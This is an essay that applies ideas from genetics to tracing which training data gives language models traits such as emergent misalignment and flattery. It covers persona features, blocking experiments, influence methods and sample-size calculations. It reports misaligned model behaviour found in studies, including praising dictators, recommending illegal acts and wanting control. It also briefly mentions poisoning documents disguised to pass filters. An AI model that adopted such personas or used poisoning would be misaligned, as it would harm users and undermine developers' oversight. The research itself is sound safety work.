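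A single feature can thus have as large an effect as thousands of training examples, as the omnigenic reading predicts. But four fifths of the chosen features had no effect, and how much a feature had changed during fine-tuning did not predict how strongly it could steer the model. Like the genes whose activity merely indicates autophagy, a feature may become more active along with misalignment without contributing to it.

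### Documents that activate a feature without producing the trait

Vetter and colleagues next looked for the documents that gave rise to these features. The models' own pretraining data is secret, so they sampled one million web pages from the open data used for Olmo and ranked them by how strongly each page activated 23 of the misalignment features. The top pages contained fictional villains, coercive relationships, sarcasm and cynical political commentary. Many came from blogs and from fan sites about fictional characters. For some features, the top pages covered a few subjects, while for others, especially those for sarcasm, the pages had little in common except their tone.

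For 21 of the 23 features, fine-tuning on the top 1,000 pages made the feature more active, but it did not reliably make the models misaligned. If the models had learned their misaligned characters from such pages, more training on them might have made the models show those characters.

Raw web pages look very different from an assistant's answers, so the researchers tried to remove that difference for three of the features. They wrote a suitable user question for each page, kept the best 1,000 pairs, and used GPT-4o-mini to remove menus and other web page clutter while preserving the human author's content and tone. Misalignment still never exceeded 4.6%, and where it reached that rate, 32% of the answers were incoherent.

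They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. These dialogues produced misalignment in up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers, with just under 10% incoherent. Dialogues based on pages for a Gemma 3 feature also produced misalignment in up to 10.8% of Gemma 2's answers. At the highest learning rate, dialogues based on random pages produced misalignment in 4.0% of Gemma 3's answers, compared with 10.4% for the selected pages. The subject matter therefore contributed, but so did the dialogue format or the machine-written style of the answers, and the experiment cannot separate those two.

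Finding a trait's sources is difficult because a page can strongly activate a feature, and training on it can strengthen that feature, without producing the trait. The ranking also measures how the finished model responds to a page, which may differ from how much the page helped to form the feature. Testing that would require adding or removing such pages during pretraining, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford to do.

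### Ranking documents by their effect on a feature

A geneticist who already knows a core gene can look for variants that change its activity instead of variants that change the trait. *Concept Influence* does the equivalent for training data by replacing the behaviour gradient in the influence function formula with the gradient of a feature's activation. The result estimates how a training example changes the feature instead of how it changes particular responses.

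Matthew Kowal and colleagues tested their method, Concept Influence, on four datasets: extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and school mathematics problems with wrong solutions. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on each dataset, ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" persona vector, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones and retrained. On all four datasets, Concept Influence reduced or increased the trait more effectively than ordinary influence functions. For insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1%, while training on a small subset with the highest influence gave about 10%.

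One of their examples suggests why ordinary influence functions did worse. When asked about taking revenge, a fine-tuned model recommended an illegal weapon and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions traced the response to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence traced it to training examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

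The method is as slow as ordinary influence functions, but dropping the curvature term and simplifying how activations depend on the weights turns it into roughly the projection difference from Chen's team. Also leaving out the model's own response gives a simpler score, the position of the training response along the vector. For 1,000 examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds, the projection difference 142 and the simplest score 57. The two simpler scores worked well on medical advice and opinions but much less reliably on the mathematics errors, presumably because a mathematical error does not make a response look evil.

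On real data, the score that took the least compute did best. Kowal and colleagues used it to select the safest 5% of a collection of human-written conversations. A model trained on this selection followed instructions as well as one trained on the whole collection, and its evil score was 0.8, compared with 2.3 for the other model.

These results fit the idea that training examples affect a trait through a persona feature. But a vector averaged over many responses may also be a less noisy measure of the trait than a handful of sampled answers. It would then rank examples better even if training worked through other features.

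Measuring a feature can also reveal effects too small to show up in behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports results from training GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, but misaligned answers first appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. If a trait has such a threshold, a removal test that only counts misaligned answers will miss many small contributions.

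One result hints that nearly every document has some effect, as nearly every active gene does in the omnigenic model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured whether the first step of training on various texts would push a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards misaligned answers. Every kind of real text did so slightly, and harmless chat did so a little more than insecure code. A random change to the weights had almost no effect. Nadaf does not know why, but the push may only reflect how any fine-tuning shifts the probabilities of the model's answers, since longer training on harmless data left misalignment at about 1%.

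### Emergent misalignment as pleiotropy

An example of insecure code that makes a model more likely to praise dictators resembles a pleiotropic variant, which affects several traits. How broadly the example affects the model depends on what the code implies about its author. As Nadaf recounts, Betley and colleagues found that broad misalignment largely disappeared when they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

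*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* proposes that pretraining teaches the model many characters, some of them malicious, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones because they make bad advice more probable. The model would then also show more of those characters' other behaviour. This is close to network pleiotropy, with a character in place of the shared gene network.

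Several measurements support the idea of a shared route. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked seven traits during fine-tuning and found that the models moved mostly along a single axis. Nadaf compared three models that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice. The resulting changes in activations had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes. Training on bad financial advice also made misaligned answers to medical questions more likely.

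However, the overlap is incomplete. Ten features in GPT-4o could control misalignment, and they caused different kinds of it. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce errors. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, and models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Misalignment therefore looks more like a family of correlated traits than a single trait, much as psychiatric disorders are genetically correlated but not identical.

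The degree of overlap may also change during training. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied how preferences for colours pass from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data. Broad shifts shared by many colours came first, followed by more specific ones. Some of the overlap lasted. When models learned from a model that preferred vermilion, their preference for red ended up increasing more than their preference for vermilion.

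Traits can also move together without sharing a feature. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a trait can spread during reinforcement learning even though the reward never mentions it, as long as the rewarded responses tend to have it. For a trait that researchers score from the text alone, a result from evolutionary biology called the Price equation gives the change in one training step:

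change in average trait = covariance of ω and s

Here s is a response's score for the trait, and the step multiplies that response's probability by ω. Suppose half of a model's responses flatter (s = 1) and half do not (s = 0). If the step multiplies the probability of each flattering response by 1.1 and of each other response by 0.9, the covariance is 0.05, and the share of flattering responses rises from 50% to 55%.

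Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, rewarding only correct answers. They varied how often the suggestion was right and measured how readily the model followed wrong ones. The equation closely matched the changes in this habit. When suggestions are usually right, following them tends to earn reward, so the training task can create the covariance. That resembles linkage disequilibrium more than pleiotropy, because a harmless habit and a rewarded one only occur together.

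Co-occurrence within the fine-tuning data can hardly explain emergent misalignment, because the insecure-code examples contain no praise of dictators. The link between insecure code and such praise must come from something the model learned earlier, perhaps from pretraining texts in which people who give malicious help also express malicious opinions.

### Does training act through the features?

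Peripheral genes affect a trait only through core genes, so fixing the activity of every core gene should block all peripheral effects. Steering a language model with a feature cannot test whether the feature plays this role. It shows that the feature can produce a trait, but training might normally produce the trait by another route.

Vetter and colleagues found signs of this difference when they tried to repair misaligned models by steering against the same features. The features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably suppress it. Steering against Gemma 3's jailbreak feature cut misalignment from 35.0% to 5.4% after training on bad medical advice, but only from 25.4% to 16.3% after training on bad legal advice. Much of the legal advice's effect may have bypassed this feature.

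Blocking features during training is a more direct test. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified 20 features in a Llama model that could both induce and repair misalignment. They then fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice while penalizing any movement of these features in the harmful direction. Nadaf used a stricter method on the Qwen model. He had it read identical responses under instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and took the main differences in activations as a small set of persona directions. He then removed these directions from the activations at every step of fine-tuning.

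| Blocking method | Misaligned answers without blocking | With blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on 20 features, one pass through the data (Ustaomeroglu and Qu) | 40% | 2.8% |
| Persona directions removed throughout fine-tuning (Nadaf) | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Random directions removed throughout fine-tuning (Nadaf) | 27.7% | 27.5% |

Taken alone, the table suggests that a few features account for nearly all of the effect. Blocking the 20 features also worked on data very different from the data used to find them. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked them while training on bad advice in other fields and on vulnerable code, misalignment fell by 93% on average, while the models still learned to give most of the narrow bad answers.

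But when training continued for more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even under a strong penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested several explanations and concluded that it was probably coming from other features in or before the same layer. They searched there again and found more features that could steer misalignment, and blocking these as well kept the rate lower. The original 20 features were therefore a main cause of misalignment, but not the only one.

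Nadaf's result comes closest to blocking every route, but the model was supposed to learn bad advice on one subject without becoming broadly misaligned, and it did not learn the advice. When the persona directions were removed during training, its score for giving the narrow bad advice fell from 0.90 to zero. Nadaf therefore cannot tell whether he blocked the path from bad advice to general misalignment or prevented the model from playing a bad adviser at all. Removing the directions from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so the finished trait may partly rely on other features. Projecting the same directions out of the weight updates, while leaving the activations alone, made no difference.

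No persona feature, or set of them, has yet met the definition of a core gene. But emergent misalignment does have a small number of causally important intermediates that different kinds of harmful data share, which is much more structure than "polygenic" implies.

It is unclear whether this extends to traits with many weak sources. The blocking experiments used narrow, deliberately harmful data, where a single dominant route seems most likely. Nobody seems to have tried them on a trait such as validating users' feelings, which Rosser and Lee could not reduce by deleting examples. A researcher could extract a vector for that habit and hold the model's activations along it fixed while fine-tuning on the ordinary data. If the model still became a competent assistant but did not learn to validate feelings, thousands of weak sources would be acting through one intermediate, as the omnigenic model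 proposes. If it learned the habit anyway, the sources would be acting through other routes, and the trait might be polygenic without being omnigenic.

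## Where does the analogy between genes and training data break down?

The formulas from genetics treat each cause as having its own effect, which researchers can estimate by comparing individuals. This assumption is accurate enough for most genetic variants to make the statistics useful. Training documents violate it in several ways. Each violation prevents a particular inference from genetics, though biology often has a partial counterpart to the violation.

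### Explaining a difference and explaining a trait

Geneticists mostly explain why individuals differ, whereas a developer whose model flatters users usually wants to know why it flatters at all. These questions can have different answers. Almost everyone is born with two legs, and most people with fewer lost a leg to injury or disease. The heritability of leg number, which is the share of its variation that genetic differences account for, is therefore close to zero, even though legs could not develop without genes.

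The same can happen with training data. If a share p of training sets contains a dataset that raises a flattery score by θ points, the dataset adds p(1 − p)θ² to the variance among models. A dataset that adds 50 points but is in every training set adds nothing to the variance, because p = 1. A dataset that adds 2 points and is in half of the training sets adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1. An association study of these models could detect the second dataset but never the first. This is probably an obstacle to comparing commercial models, since their developers all draw heavily on the public web.

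Researchers who build a datamodel avoid the problem for the examples they vary, because they choose p themselves. But they learn nothing about the effects of data they hold fixed, such as the pretraining data in a study of fine-tuning.

Training data can therefore cause a trait that hardly varies between training sets. The causes of a difference between models also need not be the causes of the trait itself. For example, the documents that explain why one model scores 52 for flattery and another scores 50 may have little to do with the 50 points that both models share.

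Those 50 points may not divide into shares. Suppose a model flatters only if its pretraining data contained flattering characters and its fine-tuning data contained agreeable answers. Removing either kind of data lowers the score from 50 to zero, so each is responsible for all 50 points, and the two shares add up to 200%.

According to *Position*, attribution researchers often confuse what caused the result of one training run with what causes the average result over runs with reshuffled data.

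Geneticists study causes that everyone shares by disabling genes in mice or in cells, and by examining the rare people who lack a working copy of a gene. The counterpart for language models is to retrain one without data that is normally included in every model's training. This is practical for fine-tuning data, but for pretraining data it means training a new model from scratch.

### Documents that can replace one another

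Additive models fit much genetic variation well, and polygenic scores for height rely on them. Documents are more likely to be interchangeable, because thousands of them may have nearly the same content. A toy example illustrates the consequences. Suppose that training on n relevant examples gives a trait this strength:

trait strength = 1 − e^(−n/100)

Strength runs from 0, where the model never shows the trait, to 1, where it always does. The curve approximates a case in which each example has a 1% chance of giving the model the trait and one success is enough.

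| Examples | Trait strength | Drop after removing one | Drop after removing 20% | Sum of all the single drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45% | 0.55 points | 7 points | 33 points |
| 300 | 95% | 0.05 points | 4 points | 15 points |
| 6,000 | 100% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Deleting 1,200 of the 6,000 examples has no measurable effect on the trait. A researcher who removed the examples one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Yet 300 of them are enough to produce the trait at 95% strength, and 60 are enough for 45%. To halve the trait's strength, a developer would have to delete all but 69 examples.

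The curve is an illustration and was not fitted to any experiment. As in the bad-advice results of Paulo and colleagues, removing a fifth of the examples changes little, and keeping only a twentieth is enough to produce the effect. But their examples differed in influence, and a single pass through 59 of them had little effect, whereas the curve predicts about 45%.

In genetics, tiny individual effects are evidence of many causes, because the effects have to add up to the heritability. If documents can replace one another, their individual effects can be tiny because the remaining documents make up for whichever one is removed. In the toy example with 300 examples, the drops from removing each example on its own add up to only 15 of the 95 points. Larger studies can't find the other 80 points, as they mostly did for the missing heritability of height, because the researcher has already measured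 every example perfectly.

The number of sources is ambiguous here, as it was for the bad advice. For the trait with 6,000 examples, 300 are nearly enough to produce the full trait, but halving it requires deleting 5,931. The Shapley value gives all the examples equal credit, which makes the effective number 6,000. An example's Shapley value is how much adding it raises the trait, averaged over every order in which the examples could be added one at a time.

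Biology has redundancy too. Many genes have a near-duplicate elsewhere in the genome, and disabling one may do little while the other still works. Additive models can still succeed, partly because most variants shift a trait only slightly from the population average, and almost any curve is approximately linear over a small range.

The toy trait would also look additive under the right conditions. If researchers train many models, including each of the 6,000 examples with 1% probability, a typical model trains on 60 examples, give or take 8, and the strength of the trait has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Additive effects account for more than 99% of that variance. If the researchers used random halves of the data instead, every model would show the trait at full strength, leaving no variance to analyse. A good additive fit in one range of training sets is therefore no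 evidence of how the trait behaves outside that range.

### How well do summed scores predict group effects?

Most attribution methods estimate a group's effect by adding up its members' scores. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains that this lets researchers calculate each score once and reuse it for groups of any size. However, the sum leaves out all interactions between examples.

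Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested the practice on five datasets, with tasks such as detecting spam and recognising handwritten digits. For each dataset, they formed 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They tried to make the approximation fail by choosing groups whose members were similar or all strongly influenced the same prediction. They then removed each group, retrained the model and compared the actual change with the sum of the group's influence scores.

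The sums ranked the groups surprisingly well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but they usually underestimated the size of the change, sometimes by a lot. Both results fit the toy curve, where removing more examples always has a larger effect and the single drops add up to less than the drop from removing the same examples together.

Identical copies show how the underestimate arises. For the simple models in this study, the effect of removing k copies of one example is approximately:

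group effect = summed influence / (1 − k × c)

Here c is the share of the model's evidence on the relevant point that comes from one copy. If c is 0.09, ten copies supply 90% of the evidence, and removing them all has ten times the predicted effect. If c is 0.01, removing ten copies has only 1.1 times the predicted effect. Two groups with the same summed influence can therefore differ ninefold in their actual effect. Koh and colleagues used this to construct artificial data on which the sums ranked groups badly, and they could not fully explain why the sums ranked groups so much better on real data.

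They studied only logistic regression, a simple method that has a single best set of weights, and left open whether neural networks would behave the same way. Later results are less encouraging. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* tested groups of similar examples on six combinations of dataset and model, some of which used small neural networks. The rank correlation between summed influence and the effect of retraining ranged from strong to almost zero. Adding a correction for every pair of examples improved the correlation in all six cases, by up to 0.67.

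The correction also matters for language models. In the same study, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples, choosing that 5% separately for each of seven tests.

| How the researchers chose the examples | Average score on seven tests | Score on grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.0 | 46.8 |
| Highest individual influence | 57.3 | 19.4 |
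| Influence with the correction for pairs | 66.9 | 52.7 |

Choosing the individually most influential examples was worse than choosing at random. A similar experiment on handwritten digits suggests that the chosen examples were too alike. Most images in a small set selected by individual influence showed the same few digits, so the model saw too little of the others.

A correction for pairs is not enough when researchers remove most of a trait's sources. On the toy curve with 300 examples, removing 60 lowers the trait by 4.1 points. The sum of individual influences predicts 3.0 points, and the correction for pairs raises this to 3.9. Removing all 300 lowers the trait by 95 points, but the corrected prediction is only 37.

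Interchangeable sources produce interactions among larger groups as well. If any one of three datasets is enough to give a model some ability, the outcome is:

outcome = 1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)

Each z is 1 if the training set includes its dataset and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying out the brackets gives a term for every pair of datasets and one for all three together. With 20 interchangeable datasets, the expansion would have more than a million terms, although the unexpanded formula would still fit on one line. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* uses compact products of this kind instead of estimating each interaction separately.

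Its main experiment used small models that learned to chain additions, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. The training data came in 24 groups. Some groups covered the same step and could replace one another, while groups covering different steps were useful only in combination. The researchers trained models on 1,024 of the 16.8 million possible selections of groups and used the results to predict those for other selections. The additive datamodel, which sums a separate effect for each group, had a normalised error of 0.669. The error was 0.348 for a model that included effects for pairs of groups and 0.071 for the best product model.

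The researchers designed that task to contain strong interactions. When they fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on facts about sport and music, the additive datamodel explained 58% of the variance in the results, and a product model explained 67%. In an ordinary news-classification task, the product model was only slightly better. How badly additive scores fail seems to vary with how much the sources overlap or depend on one another. Researchers would have to check this for each trait.

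### Thresholds

Some traits hardly appear until a model has seen enough of the relevant data. Saunshi and colleagues analysed a simple case in which a model classifies a test picture correctly only if its training set includes more than half of a certain group of similar pictures.

Suppose there are 11 such pictures, and each training set includes each of them with a probability of 90%. The model is then correct 99.97% of the time. Removing one picture lowers this by only 0.13 percentage points on average, because a training set rarely contains exactly six of them. Removing six lowers it to zero, a drop about 124 times the sum of the six individual effects. Saunshi and colleagues proved that this discrepancy can grow exponentially with the number of examples removed.

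Geneticists usually handle this problem by assuming that each person has an underlying liability to a disease, and that the disease appears only when the liability exceeds a threshold. Variants add to the liability, not directly to the risk, so equal increases in liability can raise the risk by different amounts. For example, if liability follows a bell curve and 1% of people have the disease, raising everyone's liability by half a standard deviation increases the rate to about 3.4%. Raising it by the same amount again increases the rate to about 9.2%.

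Training data can have an additive scale of this kind too. If the model of Saunshi and colleagues has a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one, the effects of the training pictures add up exactly when researchers measure the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer instead of its probability. The original datamodels used a similar measure, the margin, which may partly explain why a linear equation fitted them so well, but the fit was worst for test pictures near the boundary between a right and a wrong answer.

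The toy trait also has an additive scale:

−ln(1 − trait strength) = n/100

On this scale, every example adds 0.01 regardless of how many others there are, so removing 20% of the examples always removes 20% of the total. But nobody could use the scale to compare 6,000 examples with 4,800, because the model would fail to show the trait only about once in 7 × 10²⁰ responses with 4,800 examples, and even less often with 6,000.

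Geneticists can estimate how variants affect liability to a disease because a population includes people on both sides of the disease threshold. This method is hard to apply to language models. A set of retrained models may all be far above the threshold, in which case researchers could learn nothing about the underlying scale by counting their responses. They would need to train on much less data or measure something that keeps changing after the behaviour has levelled off, such as the activity of a persona feature.

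### The order of training

A cell has its whole genome from the start, whereas a model is trained on documents in sequence. Each document changes a model that earlier documents have already shaped, so the same document can have different effects at different points in training.

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that an example's influence can reverse during training. They trained a small network to list the properties of eight animals and plants. It first learned to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally similar species such as dogs and cats. During the first stage, training on the dog helped the network learn about the sparrow, because both are animals. While the network was learning to distinguish mammals from birds, training on the dog made its answers about the sparrow worse.

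The researchers checked this by leaving the dog out for only 100 of the 10,000 passes through the data. Leaving it out around pass 3,000 most harmed what the network learned about the cat. Leaving it out around pass 6,000, when the network was learning to tell the two apart, helped the most.

To follow influence through training, Lee and colleagues repeatedly made small random changes to the weights and recorded whether the losses on two examples rose and fell together. This works at any point in training, unlike a calculation that assumes the model has reached its best weights. Their theory predicts that influence can peak when a network switches from one way of solving a task to another. The switch adds this amount to the covariance of the two losses:

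π(1 − π) × Δ₁ × Δ₂

Here π is the probability of the old solution, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences in loss between the two solutions on the two examples. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 halfway through the switch but about 0.01 when one solution has a probability of 99%. The examples with the largest peaks should therefore be the ones whose loss differs most between the old and new solutions.

The group also tested timing in a language model with three million parameters, focusing on induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. For instance, if "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in a text, a model with this ability will predict "Potter" when "Harry" appears again. In each run, the researchers gave tokens that induction can predict four times their normal weight for 500 of the 15,000 training steps. All runs had the same starting parameters and data order, so only the timing of the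 extra weight differed.

Giving extra weight to helpful training data can slow learning if it comes too early. Without extra weight, the mechanism for induction formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight near the beginning of training delayed the mechanism or stopped it from forming properly. Extra weight between steps 2,000 and 2,500 made little difference to the timing, while extra weight after step 4,000 made the mechanism form as early as step 5,000.

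An association study gives each genetic variant one effect size, but a single effect size is less reliable for a document because the document's effect can depend on when the model trains on it. If a document encourages a trait at one stage and discourages it at another, a method that adds up its contributions over the whole run may give it a score near zero. Researchers also cannot assume that a document that increases flattery in fine-tuning would do the same in pretraining.

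The biological counterpart of training order is development. A gene may be essential while an embryo's limbs are forming and do something else in an adult. But a variant is present throughout development, and the stages come in the same order for everyone, so its average effect on adult height is still well defined. Developers can estimate a similar average effect for a document within one stage of training by shuffling the data and averaging over many runs, but shuffling documents between pretraining and fine-tuning would change the kind of training they are studying.

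The evidence on the order of training data comes from small models and from skills such as matching brackets and repeating patterns. It shows that the timing of training data can reverse its effect, but it is not known how often this happens for a disposition like flattery in a large model.

### The missing counterpart of natural selection

Natural selection helps keep common variants with large effects scarce, especially near critical genes. In O'Connor and colleagues' data, SNPs near 2,990 genes whose loss is usually harmful accounted for more heritability than SNPs near genes in general, but their average effects were about 29% smaller.

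Natural selection tends to make harmful gene variants rarer, but by default a web page does not become rarer when the models trained on it turn out badly. Although developers filter and deduplicate their data, they usually filter documents by content before training, whereas selection depends on what a variant does to the organisms that carry it. A filter for abusive language will remove insults but keep ordinary-looking datasets with surprising side effects, like those that Ye and colleagues found.

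Deduplication comes closer to selection because it limits how common a text can be. If a harmful page appears 1,000 times, removing the extra copies may greatly reduce its total effect. However, deduplication removes copies of useful and harmful pages alike, and it can miss reworded copies.

The rarity of large effects among common variants is therefore a poor reason to expect them to be rare among documents. Documents may be more like new mutations, which selection has not yet acted on and whose effects are probably much more concentrated in a few variants. A model trait could then have far fewer important sources than the figures for height or schizophrenia suggest. People can also write documents to change a model's behaviour and disguise them to pass a filter, whereas mutations arise without intent.

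But this argument shows only that large effects could survive, and the Olmo 3 removal study found no clear sign of them in the fine-tuning data for six of its seven traits.

Some parts of training resemble selection. Developers often limit how far a single batch of data can move the weights, which caps the immediate effect of any document, but not the total effect of one that appears in many batches. They may also train small models with and without a dataset and keep the dataset only if test scores improve. This selects data by its consequences, but only for whole datasets and only for what the tests measure, so a dataset that improved coding and slightly increased flattery would probably pass.

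### Readable, copyable and replaceable causes

People and language models can read a training document, and its meaning is often related to its effect, whereas a geneticist can't tell what a variant does by looking at the letter that differs. The lesson of the candidate-gene studies, that plausibility is a poor guide to causes, therefore applies less strongly to training data. For example, a language-model judge found almost all the risky financial advice that Rosser and Lee had planted.

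The lesson still partly holds, because the same kind of judge failed on the habit of validating users' feelings. Geneticists do have some clues, such as which stretches of DNA code for proteins and which are active in a given tissue, and they use these to narrow down their results.

A training set may also contain the same paragraph hundreds of times, along with summaries and paraphrases, whereas a person has at most two copies of a variant at a given position in the genome. The closest genetic counterpart is linkage disequilibrium, but there geneticists can look for the one SNP that has the effect. Among 100 copies of a paragraph, no single copy is the cause, because any of them could have had the same effect. It makes more sense to trace a trait to the whole group of copies, but the group's boundary is unclear when some of the texts are only loosely similar.

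Effect sizes also mean something different for documents. Everyone has some letter at a SNP's position, so the SNP's effect size compares one letter with another, such as an A with a G. A removal test instead compares training with a document to training without it. Replacing the document with a different version would be closer to the SNP comparison, but the result would depend on which version the researcher chose.

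In the experiments on Gemini's traits, replacing answers worked but deleting them did not. The effect of rewriting a document is a poor guide to the effect of deleting it, just as a geneticist who knows the effect of changing an A to a G would not assume that deleting the A has the same effect.

Finally, researchers can retrain a model on any data they like, as often as they can afford to, and can assign training examples at random to rule out misleading associations. Geneticists have a limited version of this advantage when they compare siblings, since chance decides which of a parent's two copies of a gene each child inherits. A randomized fine-tuning experiment may take only hours, but pretraining a large model is so expensive that researchers often have to compare the few models that already exist, much as geneticists compare existing people.

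## How should one search for sources if a trait has many small ones?

Before a researcher retrains any models, it is worth calculating how many the search would need. Boyle and colleagues describe many early gene-mapping studies as greatly underpowered, and a search for documents can likewise use too few models to detect small effects.

### The cost of finding single documents

Suppose that a researcher trains many models on random halves of 25,000 documents and scores each model for flattery. The documents' effects are equal in size and add up, and together they account for half of the variation between models. Random seeds account for the rest. For an 80% chance of detecting a particular document, the researcher needs:

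number of models = (z + 0.84)² / v

Here v is the share of the variation that one document accounts for, and z is how many standard errors from zero an estimate must be to count as significant. Without the extra 0.84, a study would miss a real effect half the time. The significance threshold is 0.05 divided by the number of tests, as in a genetic association study. The table also covers 50 groups of 500 documents, where the researcher includes or leaves out each group as a whole.

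| Step | 25,000 documents | 50 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation, v | 0.5 / 25,000 = 0.00002 | 0.5 / 50 = 0.01 |
| Significance threshold | 0.05 / 25,000 = 0.000002 | 0.05 / 50 = 0.001 |
| z | 4.75 | 3.29 |
| (z + 0.84)² | 31.3 | 17.1 |
| Models needed | about 1.6 million | about 1,700 |

If each model takes an hour to train on one machine, the search for single documents takes about 180 years and the search for groups takes about ten weeks. Nearly all of the saving arises because each group accounts for a larger share of the variation than a single document does. The looser threshold contributes less than a factor of two.

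A study that is too small can mislead. With 100,000 models, the researcher would detect about ten of the 25,000 documents and overestimate their effects more than threefold. Those ten would look like the sources of flattery, even though each of the others contributes just as much.

The figure of 1,700 assumes that groups also account for half of the variation. That assumption is roughly right if the documents in each group raise or lower flattery at random, so that most of their effects cancel. If all the documents raise flattery, groups are much easier to detect. Each document then adds about 0.013 standard deviations of the seed variation, so removing 500 of them lowers the score by about 6 standard deviations. Comparing a few models trained with and without the group would be enough to detect this drop.

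Real traits may be harder to trace, because documents can substitute for one another. Rosser and Lee removed more and more of the examples that a language-model judge had linked to presenting both sides of a question. The trait declined no faster than when they removed random examples.

### How geneticists work with groups of variants

Geneticists can learn which parts of the genome matter for a trait without identifying the causal variants. One crude way is to compare how much heritability each chromosome contributes. The contribution is roughly proportional to the chromosome's length, which Boyle and colleagues take as a hint that causal variants are spread fairly evenly across the genome.

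Finucane, Bulik-Sullivan and colleagues (2015), in *Partitioning heritability by functional annotation using genome-wide association summary statistics*, introduced a finer method called stratified LD score regression. It relies on the fact that a SNP's association with a trait also reflects the effects of its correlated neighbours:

expected χ² = 1 + Na + N × (τ₁ℓ₁ + τ₂ℓ₂ + …)

The χ² statistic measures how strong a SNP's association is, N is the number of people, and a allows for biases such as differences in ancestry. τ₁ is the heritability that each SNP in the first category contributes. The LD score ℓ₁ is the sum of the squared correlations between the tested SNP and every SNP in that category.

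For example, suppose SNPs in conserved DNA, which has changed little during mammalian evolution, contribute 0.0000067 each and all others contribute 0.00000033. In an unbiased study of 100,000 people, a SNP with an LD score of 10 for conserved DNA and 90 for the rest has an expected χ² of about 10.7. A SNP with scores of 0 and 100 has an expected χ² of 4.3. Researchers reverse this calculation, using the χ² statistics of SNPs across the genome to estimate τ for each category.

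Geneticists usually report a category's enrichment, which is its share of the heritability divided by its share of the SNPs. Finucane and colleagues found that, across 17 traits, conserved regions contained 2.6% of SNPs but accounted for about 35% of the heritability on average, an enrichment of about 13. The most enriched category can differ from the one that contributes the most heritability. When Boyle and colleagues applied the method to three diseases, the largest category of genes contributed the most heritability even though its enrichment was modest.

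The method can identify the wrong category if the right one is missing from the analysis. Finucane and colleagues simulated a trait whose causal SNPs all lay just outside regions of accessible DNA. An analysis with only two categories, accessible and not accessible, still found strong enrichment in the accessible regions. Using 53 categories gave much more accurate results.

Burden tests pool rare variants, which are hard to study one at a time. Lee, Abecasis and colleagues (2014), in *Rare-Variant Association Analysis*, consider a variant that multiplies the odds of a disease by 1.4. Detecting it takes about 6,400 people if it makes up a tenth of the copies in the population, but 540,000 if it makes up a thousandth. A burden test therefore adds up all the rare variants that a person carries in one gene:

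burden = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

Each x is the number of copies of a variant, and each w is a weight the researcher chooses, for instance to emphasise the rarest variants. The researcher then tests whether the trait changes with the burden. Such a test linked the gene PLD3 to Alzheimer's disease with a p-value of 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, although no single variant in the gene had a p-value below 10⁻⁶.

Pooling works best when most of the variants affect the trait, and in the same direction. If four variants have association scores of 2, 2, −2 and −2, a burden test adds them to get zero and detects nothing. A variance-component test adds the squared scores instead, which gives 16 regardless of the signs. Pooling can also hide a single strong variant among many that have no effect, so geneticists often run several kinds of test.

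Most of this also applies to documents. Removing a whole group resembles a burden test, and it will show no effect if the documents that encourage flattery cancel out those that discourage it. Training models on different random halves of the group resembles a variance-component test. If the models' flattery scores vary more than different seeds would explain, some documents in the group affect flattery.

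Geneticists can often halve the number of people whose DNA they sequence by choosing those with extreme trait values. This saves money when measuring the trait is cheap and sequencing is expensive. The saving does not carry over to language models, because the contents of the training set are already known and the expensive step is training a model to see which traits it has.

### Tracing behaviour to categories of documents

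*GUDA* (2026), a study of image generators, defines a group's influence as the difference between a model trained on all the data and one trained without that group. A group can be all the data from one source, in one genre or in one style. Goodfire got its best result with groups defined by source, when it left out the preference data from four of the twenty models that wrote the responses. Searching over twenty sources takes far fewer retrainings than searching over 378,000 preference pairs.

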